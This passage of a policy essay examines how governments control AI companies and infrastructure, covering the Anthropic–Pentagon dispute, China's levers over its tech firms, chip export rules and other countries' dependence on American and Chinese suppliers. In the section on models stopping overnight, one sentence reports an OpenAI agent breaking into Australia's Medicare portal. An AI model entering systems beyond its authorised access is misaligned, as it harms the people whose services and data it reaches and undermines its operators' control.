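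There is also a practical argument against requiring a company's permission. Michael testified that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic presumably meant to offer flexibility, but an officer facing an incoming attack cannot wait for a company to answer a call. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

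Anthropic can answer that refusing to sell something is not the same as giving orders to the military. The Pentagon remained free to buy from someone else, and Anthropic offered to help it do so. Developers also know things about their models that the buyer may not. If a manufacturer believes its product will kill the wrong people, it has good reason not to sell it for that purpose, even if the purpose is legal. Congress could restrict AI surveillance, but that may take years, and an agency could start using a new model tomorrow.

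These positions are less opposed than the public quarrel suggested. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon "may choose its contractors", and Lin agreed. The government could have accepted Anthropic's right to refuse and still cancelled the contract. The democratic argument justifies giving officials control over military policy, but it does not obviously justify punishing a supplier that declines to take part. It is an even weaker defence of Trump's ban, which applied to agencies with no military role.

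The argument for compulsion would be stronger if only one company could supply what the government needed. When one of several suppliers refuses, the government can buy from another with some inconvenience. If a single company had a model that the country needed to survive an attack, its refusal could come close to a veto over defence policy. Congress might then reasonably require the company to sell, preferably under a law that specifies when officials can compel a sale, what they must pay and which uses remain forbidden.

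### What Anthropic's refusal achieved

Hegseth had told Amodei that other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the safeguards in that agreement "safety theater". Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but only in their personal capacities. Anthropic's refusal therefore affected which company supplied the military more than what the military could do. If all the leading developers had insisted on the same limits, Hegseth would have had to accept them, do without frontier AI, or try to compel a company to sell.

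Anthropic refused the Pentagon without collapsing. It estimated that the February orders could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, but its annualised revenue grew by more than half between March and May. Lin gave this growth little weight because she had already suspended the orders. The growth shows that Anthropic could do without the Pentagon's business, but not that it could have survived if Amazon and Google had obeyed Hegseth's boycott.

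The government also needed Anthropic more than its public statements implied. On 17 April, six weeks after the designation, Amodei discussed possible collaboration on Mythos with senior White House officials. News outlets reported around that time that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was starting to use the model. Some officials were thus working with a company that others had labelled a threat. As with AT&T in the 1950s, this division within the government gave the company room to resist.

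This outcome does not fit the idea that AI companies are becoming sovereign. Anthropic kept its restrictions with the help of a federal judge, and it switched off its best models when it received an export directive. But the state was divided, since one court protected the company from officials whom another court supported. OpenAI's conduct better fits Bremmer's account of fusion, since it took the military contract and held back its model when asked, both without a public fight.

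Technology trade groups had supported Anthropic in court, and one of them expressed concern about the September ruling, according to Jones (2026), *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute*. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The risk extends beyond the Pentagon, because any agency head can use section 4713. If the ruling stands, a future health or homeland security secretary could cite it when excluding an AI supplier that rejects the agency's terms, although the exclusion would cover only that agency's purchases.

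## How China's party-state directs its technology companies

No leading Chinese AI company has openly defied its government as Anthropic did. The Chinese Communist Party controls the government, the army and the courts, so one of them is unlikely to protect a company from another. Most of these companies are privately owned and manage their own daily business, but the party-state, as scholars call the party and the government together, influences their owners through party members, small shareholdings, laws, licences, money and control over who may leave the country.

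### Party committees and golden shares

The party's constitution calls for a party organisation in any company with at least three party members, and company law requires firms to support that organisation's activities. In a private company, the party committee recruits members, studies policy and passes on official views. It cannot legally overrule the board, but managers know that it reports to higher party bodies. In April 2018 regulators permanently closed a joke app run by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, because they considered it vulgar. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologised and promised to strengthen the party's work inside the company and increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

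A golden share is a small holding that carries special rights, such as a board seat or a veto. In April 2021 a company owned by three state bodies, one of them a fund set up by the internet regulator, bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. State investors took 1 percent of an Alibaba subsidiary in January 2023. The size of a stake is a poor guide to the control it gives, since the American government owns a far larger share of Intel but took no board seat.

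### Security laws and licences

The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to cooperate with intelligence work. Requests under it are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how often AI companies receive them or whether any company has objected.

The government has used its data security powers more openly. The ride-hailing company Didi sold shares in New York on 30 June 2021, although Chinese officials had reportedly urged it to wait. The internet regulator opened a review two days later, and on 4 July it told app stores to remove Didi's app. Didi left the New York Stock Exchange the following year, and the regulator fined it about $1.2 billion.

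Since August 2023, companies have also needed official clearance before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. They must submit a security assessment, register their algorithms and uphold "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should check that a model refuses at least 95 percent of a set of questions it is supposed to refuse. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until 31 August. The American reviews of 2026 also take place before release, but no published law makes them compulsory.

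### State money and contracts

Government venture funds invested $912 billion in Chinese companies over a decade, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*. About 23 percent, or $210 billion, went to AI. The money came from taxes, land sales, and state-owned companies and banks. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) finds that these funds have multiplied since 2014 and have gradually come to grow faster than private ones. About one in three Chinese start-ups took money directly from state investors between 2019 and 2023, according to investment bank figures cited in KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy*.

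Of the 4,115 AI firms with both government and private investors, 71 percent received government money first. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) suggests that private investors treat a local government's investment as a sign of a firm's quality. However, many local funds must invest in their own region, including places where private investors rarely look. These funds might just find firms earlier, and some of those firms would have attracted private money anyway.

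DeepSeek at first had no state investors because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it through his hedge fund. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that Liang kept control of the company by leading its funding round in June 2026. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions joined a later round of nearly $16 billion. Registration records described in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* list two state-owned telephone companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, alongside private investors such as Tencent. The state-backed holdings give state bodies an interest in DeepSeek's success and probably more information about its plans, though they do not automatically carry the rights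 of a golden share.

Government contracts can provide companies with data as well as revenue. In August 2018 a city police department in Heilongjiang province hired an AI firm to build a facial-recognition system for at least 30 million people, more faces than any private customer could have offered the firm.

### Limits on leaving: the Manus case

Manus, a start-up founded in China, makes AI agents that carry out tasks such as market research and coding. In May 2025 it raised $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark. It then closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore, partly to avoid American limits on investment in Chinese AI, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). At the end of December Meta bought it for more than $2 billion.

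Chinese officials began investigating the purchase almost immediately. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that they had barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, ordered the companies to undo the completed deal. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June Meta had told its staff to phase out Manus's product, and the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back. Manus announced on 11 August that it would become independent again. *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) quotes Manus as saying it had to comply with rules "in specific parts of the world", and adds that some users might lose their data.

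Neither company had its headquarters in China, but both had reasons to obey. The founders could not leave China, and Meta earned about $18 billion in 2024 from advertisers based there. Officials were also trying to prevent similar sales. Bloomberg reported in April that they had told several AI companies, including Moonshot, to refuse American investment unless the government approved it.

### Ant and Alibaba, from punishment to favour

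On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, gave a speech accusing Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops and regulators of holding back innovation. He also controlled Ant, a payments and lending company that was about to raise at least $34 billion in the largest share sale ever. Regulators summoned him on 2 November. The next day the Shanghai exchange suspended the sale, two days before trading was due to begin. Ma disappeared from public view until January, and nobody has publicly established whether the authorities detained him.

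The speech probably affected the timing, but regulators also had a financial reason to act. Ant had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans but kept only about 2 percent, or 34 billion yuan, on its books, so banks and investors would have borne most of the losses if borrowers had defaulted. Draft rules published on 2 November would have required online lenders to fund at least 30 percent of loans they made jointly with banks. Applied to all of Ant's consumer loans, that would be about 510 billion yuan. Ant was about to sell shares to investors, and its profits depended on not having to fund that large a share of its loans.

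In April 2021 the antitrust regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for forcing merchants to sell only on its platforms. The fine equalled 4 percent of Alibaba's 2019 sales in China; the law allowed up to 10 percent. Alibaba accepted the penalty the same day. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023. That July, regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries about $1 billion and signalled that their campaign was ending. By then Alibaba's share price had fallen as much as 80 percent from its 2020 peak, although China's pandemic lockdowns and stronger competitors also contributed.

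On 17 February 2025 President Xi Jinping met leading entrepreneurs in Beijing. Ma sat in the front row, and Liang also attended. Baidu's founder did not appear in footage of the meeting, and Baidu's shares promptly lost about $2.4 billion in value, which suggests how much investors think official favour is worth. A week later Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years, though competition might have led it to do so anyway.

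Official favour did not exempt Alibaba from regulation. In January 2026 competition officials opened an inquiry into food delivery, where Alibaba was fighting an expensive price war. The government had plainly not wanted to destroy the company. It removed Ma from control of Ant and ended practices it disliked, but left Alibaba able to build AI models that the country later wanted.

### Protest and the demand for facial recognition

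Punishing founders may discourage invention, but a government also funds it by buying surveillance technology. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether facial recognition helps Chinese officials suppress protest and whether the resulting contracts help AI firms innovate. They combined nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also collected the software registrations of 7,837 facial-recognition firms, of which 1,095 had won police or other public security contracts.

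The economists first compared each prefecture, an administrative area that usually includes a city and its surroundings, with itself over time. They adjusted for nationwide changes and for local income, population and government revenue. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its usual variation, security agencies' purchases of facial recognition rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. This means roughly 18 more incidents led to 0.7 more contracts. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so officials seem to have been mainly reacting to it.

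Unrest and purchases might still share a hidden cause, such as a local political dispute. Beraja and colleagues therefore predicted local unrest using weather, which can affect whether people gather but which officials cannot control. Because storms matter most when people are inclined to protest, the prediction combined local weather with whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China. They then measured how purchases responded to the predicted part of unrest alone. This method gave a larger effect, between 0.35 and 0.38. However, it splits the data at random, and the median result over 100 different splits was 0.24, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

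Measuring whether the technology reduced later protest was harder, because officials buy it where they expect trouble. The study asked instead whether weather that favours protest had less effect in places that already had more facial recognition. With A as a prefecture's accumulated purchases, measured in standard deviations above the average, the main estimate was

effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × A.

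The effect is 0.92 in a prefecture with average purchases and 0.69, a quarter less, in one with purchases a standard deviation higher. AI bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, made no clear difference. This is some evidence that the reduction came from police use of the technology, and not just from having a modern local government. But in the main version of the test, the 0.23 difference was significant only at the 10 percent level, which is weaker than the 5 percent standard economists usually prefer. Some versions with more controls met the 5 percent standard.

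Facial recognition seemed to dampen protest more where police had also bought surveillance cameras, while cameras alone had no clear effect. By the same estimates, places with more of both had more unrest than usual in average weather, and less only when the weather clearly favoured protest. Officials may have bought the equipment because they expected unrest there. The study therefore shows that facial recognition made unrest less sensitive to weather, but not how many protests it prevented overall.

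### What the contracts did for AI firms

*AI-tocracy* also followed firms after their first security contract from a prefecture with above-average unrest. Within two years they had released about 10 more software products than expected, an increase of 49 percent. About five of the extra products were for commercial customers, such as shops. The firms had not been growing unusually fast beforehand.

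These firms might have benefited from political connections rather than police work, so the economists compared them with firms that won contracts from other public bodies in equally restless places. The firms with police contracts still released about 10 more products, but after accounting for the size of the firm and contract, the difference fell to four and was no longer statistically significant. A version of the analysis that used weather to predict unrest also found a difference of about four, which was significant. Firms with police contracts were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting, a large difference in an industry where very few firms export.

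An earlier paper, *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022), tried to isolate the value of government data. It compared firms by whether their first police contract came from a prefecture with many cameras per person or one with few. Both groups worked for the police, so prestige and connections should explain less of the difference between them. Police video can help a firm train software that it later sells to shops, but police work can also take engineers away from commercial products, so the overall effect on commercial software could have been positive or negative.

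Three years after the contract, commercial releases had risen by about 5.8 products per firm for contracts in prefectures with few cameras and by about 7.7 for those in prefectures with many. The difference of 1.9 equals 20 percent of what these firms had typically produced before. Firms with contracts in high-camera prefectures also released 2.9 more government products, so police work did not crowd out commercial work. The result held when the economists excluded Beijing and Shanghai, or contracts from a firm's home province. However, they did not observe how much data each firm received, and the program that sorted software by customer was right only about 72 percent of the time.

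Much of this may not apply to today's leading AI models. Facial recognition needs pictures of faces, which the police have plenty of, while a language model learns mostly from text and code. The contracts also date from before the current AI boom. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI or that its AI success rests mainly on repression. They studied only facial-recognition firms, so they could not tell whether security contracts drew talent and money away from other kinds of AI. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021) had warned of this in an earlier version of the data study, arguing that a surveillance state's demand could promote growth but also distort innovation. The mechanism is not unique to autocracies, since American military research helped create the internet.

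### How the American system differs

A Chinese company that opposes a government demand can object privately, delay or try to leave, but it has no independent legislature or opposition party to turn to. Ministries and local governments sometimes disagree, which gives companies some leeway, but a decision by Xi settles the matter. In the United States, a company can refuse the government publicly, and other parts of the state may support it. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, won in one federal court and kept discussing its models with the White House.

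Chinese companies can sue government agencies, and plaintiffs sometimes win against local officials. Major technology companies have not publicly sued over the measures that mattered most, and the party supervises the judges who would hear such cases. Courts could not have helped Manus, because China's foreign investment law makes security review decisions final. American judges also cannot overrule a president's decision to block a foreign takeover, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the government must first show the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond.

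China and the United States differ more in how a company can get an order lifted than in how quickly orders take effect. In the United States, Anthropic won a suspension of the February orders within weeks of suing, while in China, Alibaba had to wait for the government's priorities to change. The speed of orders varies in China. Ant's share sale stopped within a day of the regulators' meeting with Ma, but the Manus order came about four months after the purchase, and the separation took more than three months after that. American orders can also take effect quickly, and Anthropic switched off two models as soon as it received an export directive.

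### Bargaining, evasion and the cost of control

Many Chinese companies grew large by working around the rules. China restricts foreign ownership of internet businesses, so Alibaba and others sold foreigners shares in offshore companies that have contracts with the Chinese business but don't own it. Officials tolerated this for two decades because it brought in foreign capital. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues in *High Wire* (2024) that Chinese regulation tends to swing between leniency and sudden crackdowns, partly because officials wait for signals from the top. Her account fits the Ant case better than the idea that the government constantly directs every company.

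Companies also influence the rules. The April 2023 draft of the generative AI rules would have made developers guarantee that their training data was accurate. After companies and scholars objected, the final version required developers only to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and it exempted services not offered to the public.

China's government has thousands of investment funds, but it may have less control over the money than the total amount suggests. Local officials want investment and jobs, which can lead them to back poor projects. A district of Wuhan supported HSMC, a chip company that promised a factory worth 128 billion yuan although its founders had little experience in the industry. The money ran out in 2020, and the district had to take over the company.

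Direct pressure can slow innovation too. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, which Beijing wanted to promote because of American export controls. Training repeatedly failed, which delayed the model, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for that work. The episode also shows that a company could abandon official advice when it did not work.

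Nobody knows how much further ahead Chinese AI would be with less control. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American leaders despite having far less compute, so control has not prevented them from competing. But these companies started when founders could still hope to sell shares abroad or move to Singapore. After the Manus case, an ambitious engineer who wants American investors has a good reason to leave China before starting a company.

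## How other countries come to depend on the two superpowers and their companies

Most countries have no frontier AI company under their own authority. Their hospitals, ministries and businesses rent computers and models from companies under American or Chinese authority, so an order from Washington or Beijing can stop a service in a country that had no say in the decision. How much power this gives the two governments depends on how easily those customers could switch to other suppliers.

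### Hubs and what a state can do with them

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) argued in *Weaponised interdependence* that economic networks tend to grow around a few hubs. Many scholars of international relations had expected trade to make countries depend on one another, discouraging each from cutting the others off. Hubs form because newcomers usually connect to whoever already has the most connections. If they choose in proportion to those connections, a bank with 50 will gain new ones ten times as fast as a bank with five, and the gap between them will keep widening. Leaving a hub is difficult because a member that leaves alone loses its connections to everyone who stays.

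Companies create hubs to save money, but the state that governs a hub can watch what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard could see every cell. The state can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Both happened at SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks. Britain had used its telegraph cables in much the same ways a century earlier.

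A state can use a hub to pressure other countries only if they need the hub, the state has legal authority over it, and nobody can build a substitute quickly. Edward Fishman, a former American sanctions official, argues in *Foreign Affairs* that a country needs something close to a monopoly, not just a leading market position. But the state may not have to cut anyone off. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the concept in terms of bargaining advantage, which a credible threat can provide.

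A state can lack some legal powers over a hub even when the hub is on its own territory. In 2019 Farrell and Newman judged that the United States could collect information from its internet companies but lacked the institutions to make them cut other countries off. Export law now provides some of that power over AI. In June 2026, for example, a directive led Anthropic to switch off two models, and its customers abroad lost access to them.

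### Chips

The United States has authority over advanced chips even though Taiwan makes most of them. American export law covers many goods made abroad with American software or equipment, and advanced chip factories need both. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department used this power to restrict China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022).

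The United States has both tightened and loosened the controls since then. A 2023 rule extended them to Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they operate, and in December 2024 the department blacklisted another 140 firms and organisations involved in advanced chipmaking. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for chips going almost anywhere, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May. In January 2026 officials began to judge licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming they would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* adds that these exports may not exceed half the computing power shipped to customers in the United States.

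Chinese companies also had ways around the controls. Quartz (2026) reports that some may have bought Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia because they thought the licence rule no longer applied there. In May 2026 the department declared that the rule still applied. Other companies rented chips in foreign data centres, which was legal because the chips never entered China.

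The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, restricts this renting indirectly. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. A data centre that takes on such a customer later also needs a licence, and data centres that already have such customers must get one by 17 February 2027.

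*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "aggregate TPP". A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, and the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on a variant of the H100. A data centre just below the threshold could therefore train V3 in about five months. But by late 2025 the largest frontier developers were already using more than a thousand times as much computing power as such a data centre has.

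The rule also produces a panopticon effect, because American officials will learn much more about who uses advanced chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Data centres must find out who owns and controls their customers. Exporters need a licence to send the chips to any of these five countries, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports. A government that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions or lose access to chips, so Malaysia now has a strong reason to help enforce an American law against its own data centres' customers.

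The chip rule's effects on Chinese developers appeared within days. Sources told Reuters that Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Z.AI had already missed its November date for GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). The chip rule could delay the model into 2027.

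These forecasts come from anonymous people, and Chinese companies may want to exaggerate the harm to get the rule softened. But the delay to GLM-5.5 shows that Chinese developers depended on American models as well as American chips. OpenAI and Anthropic can restrict access to their models without an order from the US government.

### Whether controls create their own substitutes

Critics of export controls say that a country that loses access to a product will learn to make it. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has argued this for years, though he has an obvious interest in selling to China. The controls did give Chinese AI companies, which had preferred Nvidia's chips, a reason to buy from Huawei, and their orders help pay for Huawei's next designs.

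But China had wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It set up a national chip fund in 2014 and added a third, worth 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), in 2024. In 2023 Huawei released a phone whose main chip the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made without extreme ultraviolet machines, which surprised many American officials. Two years later, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025, when Nvidia sold millions. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but that it had not yet produced a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

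So the controls have increased Chinese demand for substitutes much faster than the supply. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026) suggests that the American lead in computing power grew under the controls, although Introl sells data-centre services and is not a strong source for this. DeepSeek's failed attempts to train on Huawei chips showed that China could have domestic chips and still be unable to replace Nvidia's, although DeepSeek still plans to install many more Huawei chips.

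Developers can also reduce the number of chips they need. In November 2026 Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, matches models about three to four times as large. But American developers can copy such improvements and use them with more chips.

The strength of the objection therefore depends partly on when AI's most important effects arrive. If they arrive before about 2030, a Chinese substitute that is ready only then would come too late to matter much. If they take decades, the United States may have given up its largest foreign market for a few years' advantage and created a competitor that sells chips to everyone else.

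### Cloud services and the court in The Hague

American companies have around 70 percent of the European cloud market, so Europeans have worried for years that Washington could cut off their cloud services. A dispute in 2025 made that worry more concrete. In February Trump imposed sanctions that barred Americans from providing services to Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

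Microsoft denied that it had ever stopped or suspended its services to the court, and said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Both versions may be accurate, because an organisation can keep its email while one member loses his. It is unclear whether Microsoft closed the official's account or the court did so to protect its other accounts.

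The sanctions could have this effect without mentioning Microsoft, because any American supplier would have faced the same legal risk. The court also had good reason to fear that the sanctions would be extended to the whole institution. By October, news outlets reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

The panopticon effect is less visible but reaches more people. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American court can require a company to hand over data it controls even if the data is stored in Europe. In June 2025, a Microsoft lawyer told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French approval. He said this had not happened.

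### When a model stops overnight

A hospital in Portugal might use an American model to summarise patient records, draft letters and check prescriptions. If it suddenly lost access, it would still have its records, provided it kept them on its own computers. It would lose the model, any custom version on the developer's servers, and the automatic steps that connected the model to its other software. A rival's model might be just as capable, but the hospital would have to test it before trusting it with prescriptions. Until then, staff could do the work by hand if the hospital still employed enough people who knew how.

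A ministry would face similar problems on a larger scale. If AI agents handled 10,000 benefit claims a day and nobody could replace them, an 18-day interruption like the one in June would leave 180,000 claims waiting. Marciniak thinks dependence is most dangerous when a service is important, the supplier is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and the people affected cannot appeal effectively. All four conditions would apply to a ministry outside the United States after an American export directive. The ministry could not easily challenge the order and might never learn the reason for it.

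Governments also need the strongest models to defend against hackers. Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June 2026 after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost access days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). During the dispute, Washington restored access first to a group of large American companies and agencies, while European officials, who had no part in it, had to wait for the outcome.

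Segal warns that AI firms could also decide on their own to cut off weaker states in a dispute over taxes or content moderation. The firms also control what foreign governments find out about incidents involving their AI. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. According to Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, OpenAI learned of the break-in in August but told the government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox.

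### The bargains open to other countries

The Gulf states have traded money and energy for access to chips. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts, about as much power as five large nuclear reactors produce. Reuters reported a preliminary deal to let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The Emirati company G42 would get a fifth of them and American companies the rest. In return the Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates, and to prevent the chips from reaching China. The country had already pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years.

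In November 2025 the Commerce Department gave its first approvals, allowing G42 and Humain, a Saudi state company, to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. G42's limit was about a third of its share for one year under the reported deal. The Emirates gained computing power that few countries can match, and its state funds own parts of OpenAI and xAI. But every shipment needs American approval, and American companies will run most of the chips.

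European governments have mostly bargained over who controls the data. Amazon opened a "sovereign" cloud in Germany in January 2026, part of a plan to invest €7.8 billion there by 2040. A separate German company runs it with staff who live in the EU. Amazon says the cloud could keep operating if its connection to the rest of the world failed, which would help protect customers against a sudden shutdown. But Amazon owns the German company, so American courts may have some authority over it. In France, the defence firm Thales controls S3NS, a cloud that uses Google's technology. American courts have less authority over S3NS, but it would struggle without Google's updates.

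A fully European alternative would cost far more. The EU has proposed a €20 billion fund for up to five large AI data centres, which is less than half of what OpenAI alone planned to spend on computing in 2026.

Countries could also pool their resources. In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to get "at the table" or end up "on the menu". Political analyst Lindsay Newman replies that companies have already taken the seats. She notes that Nvidia's market value is close to Germany's yearly output, but this is misleading because it compares a company's total value with one year of a country's production. Her more persuasive evidence is that nearly all notable AI models come from the United States and China. Segal doubts that middle powers could ever catch up if AI begins to improve itself.

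For many governments, Chinese open-weight models are the cheapest way to reduce their dependence on American companies. In November 2025, Singapore's national AI programme chose Alibaba's Qwen as the basis for a model in South-East Asian languages. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so seven chips can hold the model. At $25,000 each, they would cost about $175,000. Serving a whole country would take many more chips, but the developer could not switch off a model that a government runs on its own hardware.

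The Chinese government could stop Chinese companies from publishing their next models. The models may also give answers that satisfy Chinese censors, although users can retrain them to change some of those answers. A country that uses Chinese models to avoid depending on American ones may still depend on American hardware, because the chips that run them will probably be Nvidia's.

### Leverage over the superpowers

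The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could together stop the production of advanced AI chips, but none has come close to threatening the United States with this. The most advanced machines made by the Dutch company ASML use light sources made in California, so the United States can block their sale. The Dutch government can also block it, and has mainly used this authority in ways the United States wanted. In 2019, after American lobbying, it did not renew ASML's licence to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, and ASML has never sold one there.

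Taiwan has tried using chips as leverage against a weaker country. In September 2025 it restricted chip exports to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's representative office, but it suspended the measure two days later. Taiwan is unlikely to try this against the United States, which sells it most of its weapons. Taiwanese companies have promised to invest $250 billion in America under a January 2026 trade agreement. As TSMC builds more factories in Arizona, more chipmaking will come under American authority, which will reduce Taiwan's leverage.

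China has used its own chokepoint more boldly. It refines around 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and factory motors. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of them, and some car factories soon had to stop work. In *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, a post on Programmable Mutter, Farrell recounts a speech that June in which Secretary of State Marco Rubio admitted that China had "cornered the market". In July the administration agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of a weaker chip, the H20, and Lutnick said this was part of a deal over rare earths.

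China announced much wider export controls on rare earths in October. It suspended them for a year after Trump and Xi met later that month, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its blacklist to companies' subsidiaries. China had thus used its control over rare earths to get the United States to ease its own restrictions. China's leverage could also weaken as other countries develop substitutes for its supplies, and the United States has started paying for mines and magnet factories. These take years to build, but the technology is less difficult than that of an extreme ultraviolet machine.

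### What the superpowers have agreed with each other

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Washington in September 2026. CBS News (2026) reports that they agreed to set up an AI safety channel. Mills (2026) reports that the summit produced no agreement, but that the two governments would continue an AI dialogue and discuss how to notify each other of incidents. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump preferred to leave regulation as it was.

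Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the remote-access rule took effect. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they also agreed to maintain their trade truce and discussed roughly $60 billion in tariff reductions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that both leaders wanted humans to always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how this would work. Human involvement could mean anything from approving a list of targets in seconds to spending a day checking each one.

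Further agreement between the superpowers could spread or concentrate control, depending on its terms. A channel for communicating about incidents gives neither government new power over anyone else, and other countries would benefit if it prevented a war. An agreement on who may train powerful models could concentrate control. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 probably kept many countries from building nuclear weapons, but it recognised only five nuclear powers, which promised to pursue disarmament and still have their weapons. A similar AI treaty could make everyone safer while permanently excluding Europe, India and the Gulf from developing frontier AI.

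Smaller countries also gain from the superpowers' rivalry. The Emirates could ask for many chips partly because American officials feared they would otherwise buy from Huawei. Chinese companies have more reason to publish their models while they are trying to win customers from American competitors. If Washington and Beijing divided the market or jointly restricted open-weight models, other countries would lose those alternatives. The agreements of 2026 fall far short of that, and the American chip rule suggests that the two governments still trust each other very little.

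## How control of companies and infrastructure passes to single individuals

Some of the companies that other countries depend on are controlled by one or two people. In most large companies, shareholders elect a board of directors, which hires the chief executive and can dismiss them. But a founder who keeps a majority of the votes chooses the directors, so nobody else can dismiss the founder.

### Ten votes a share

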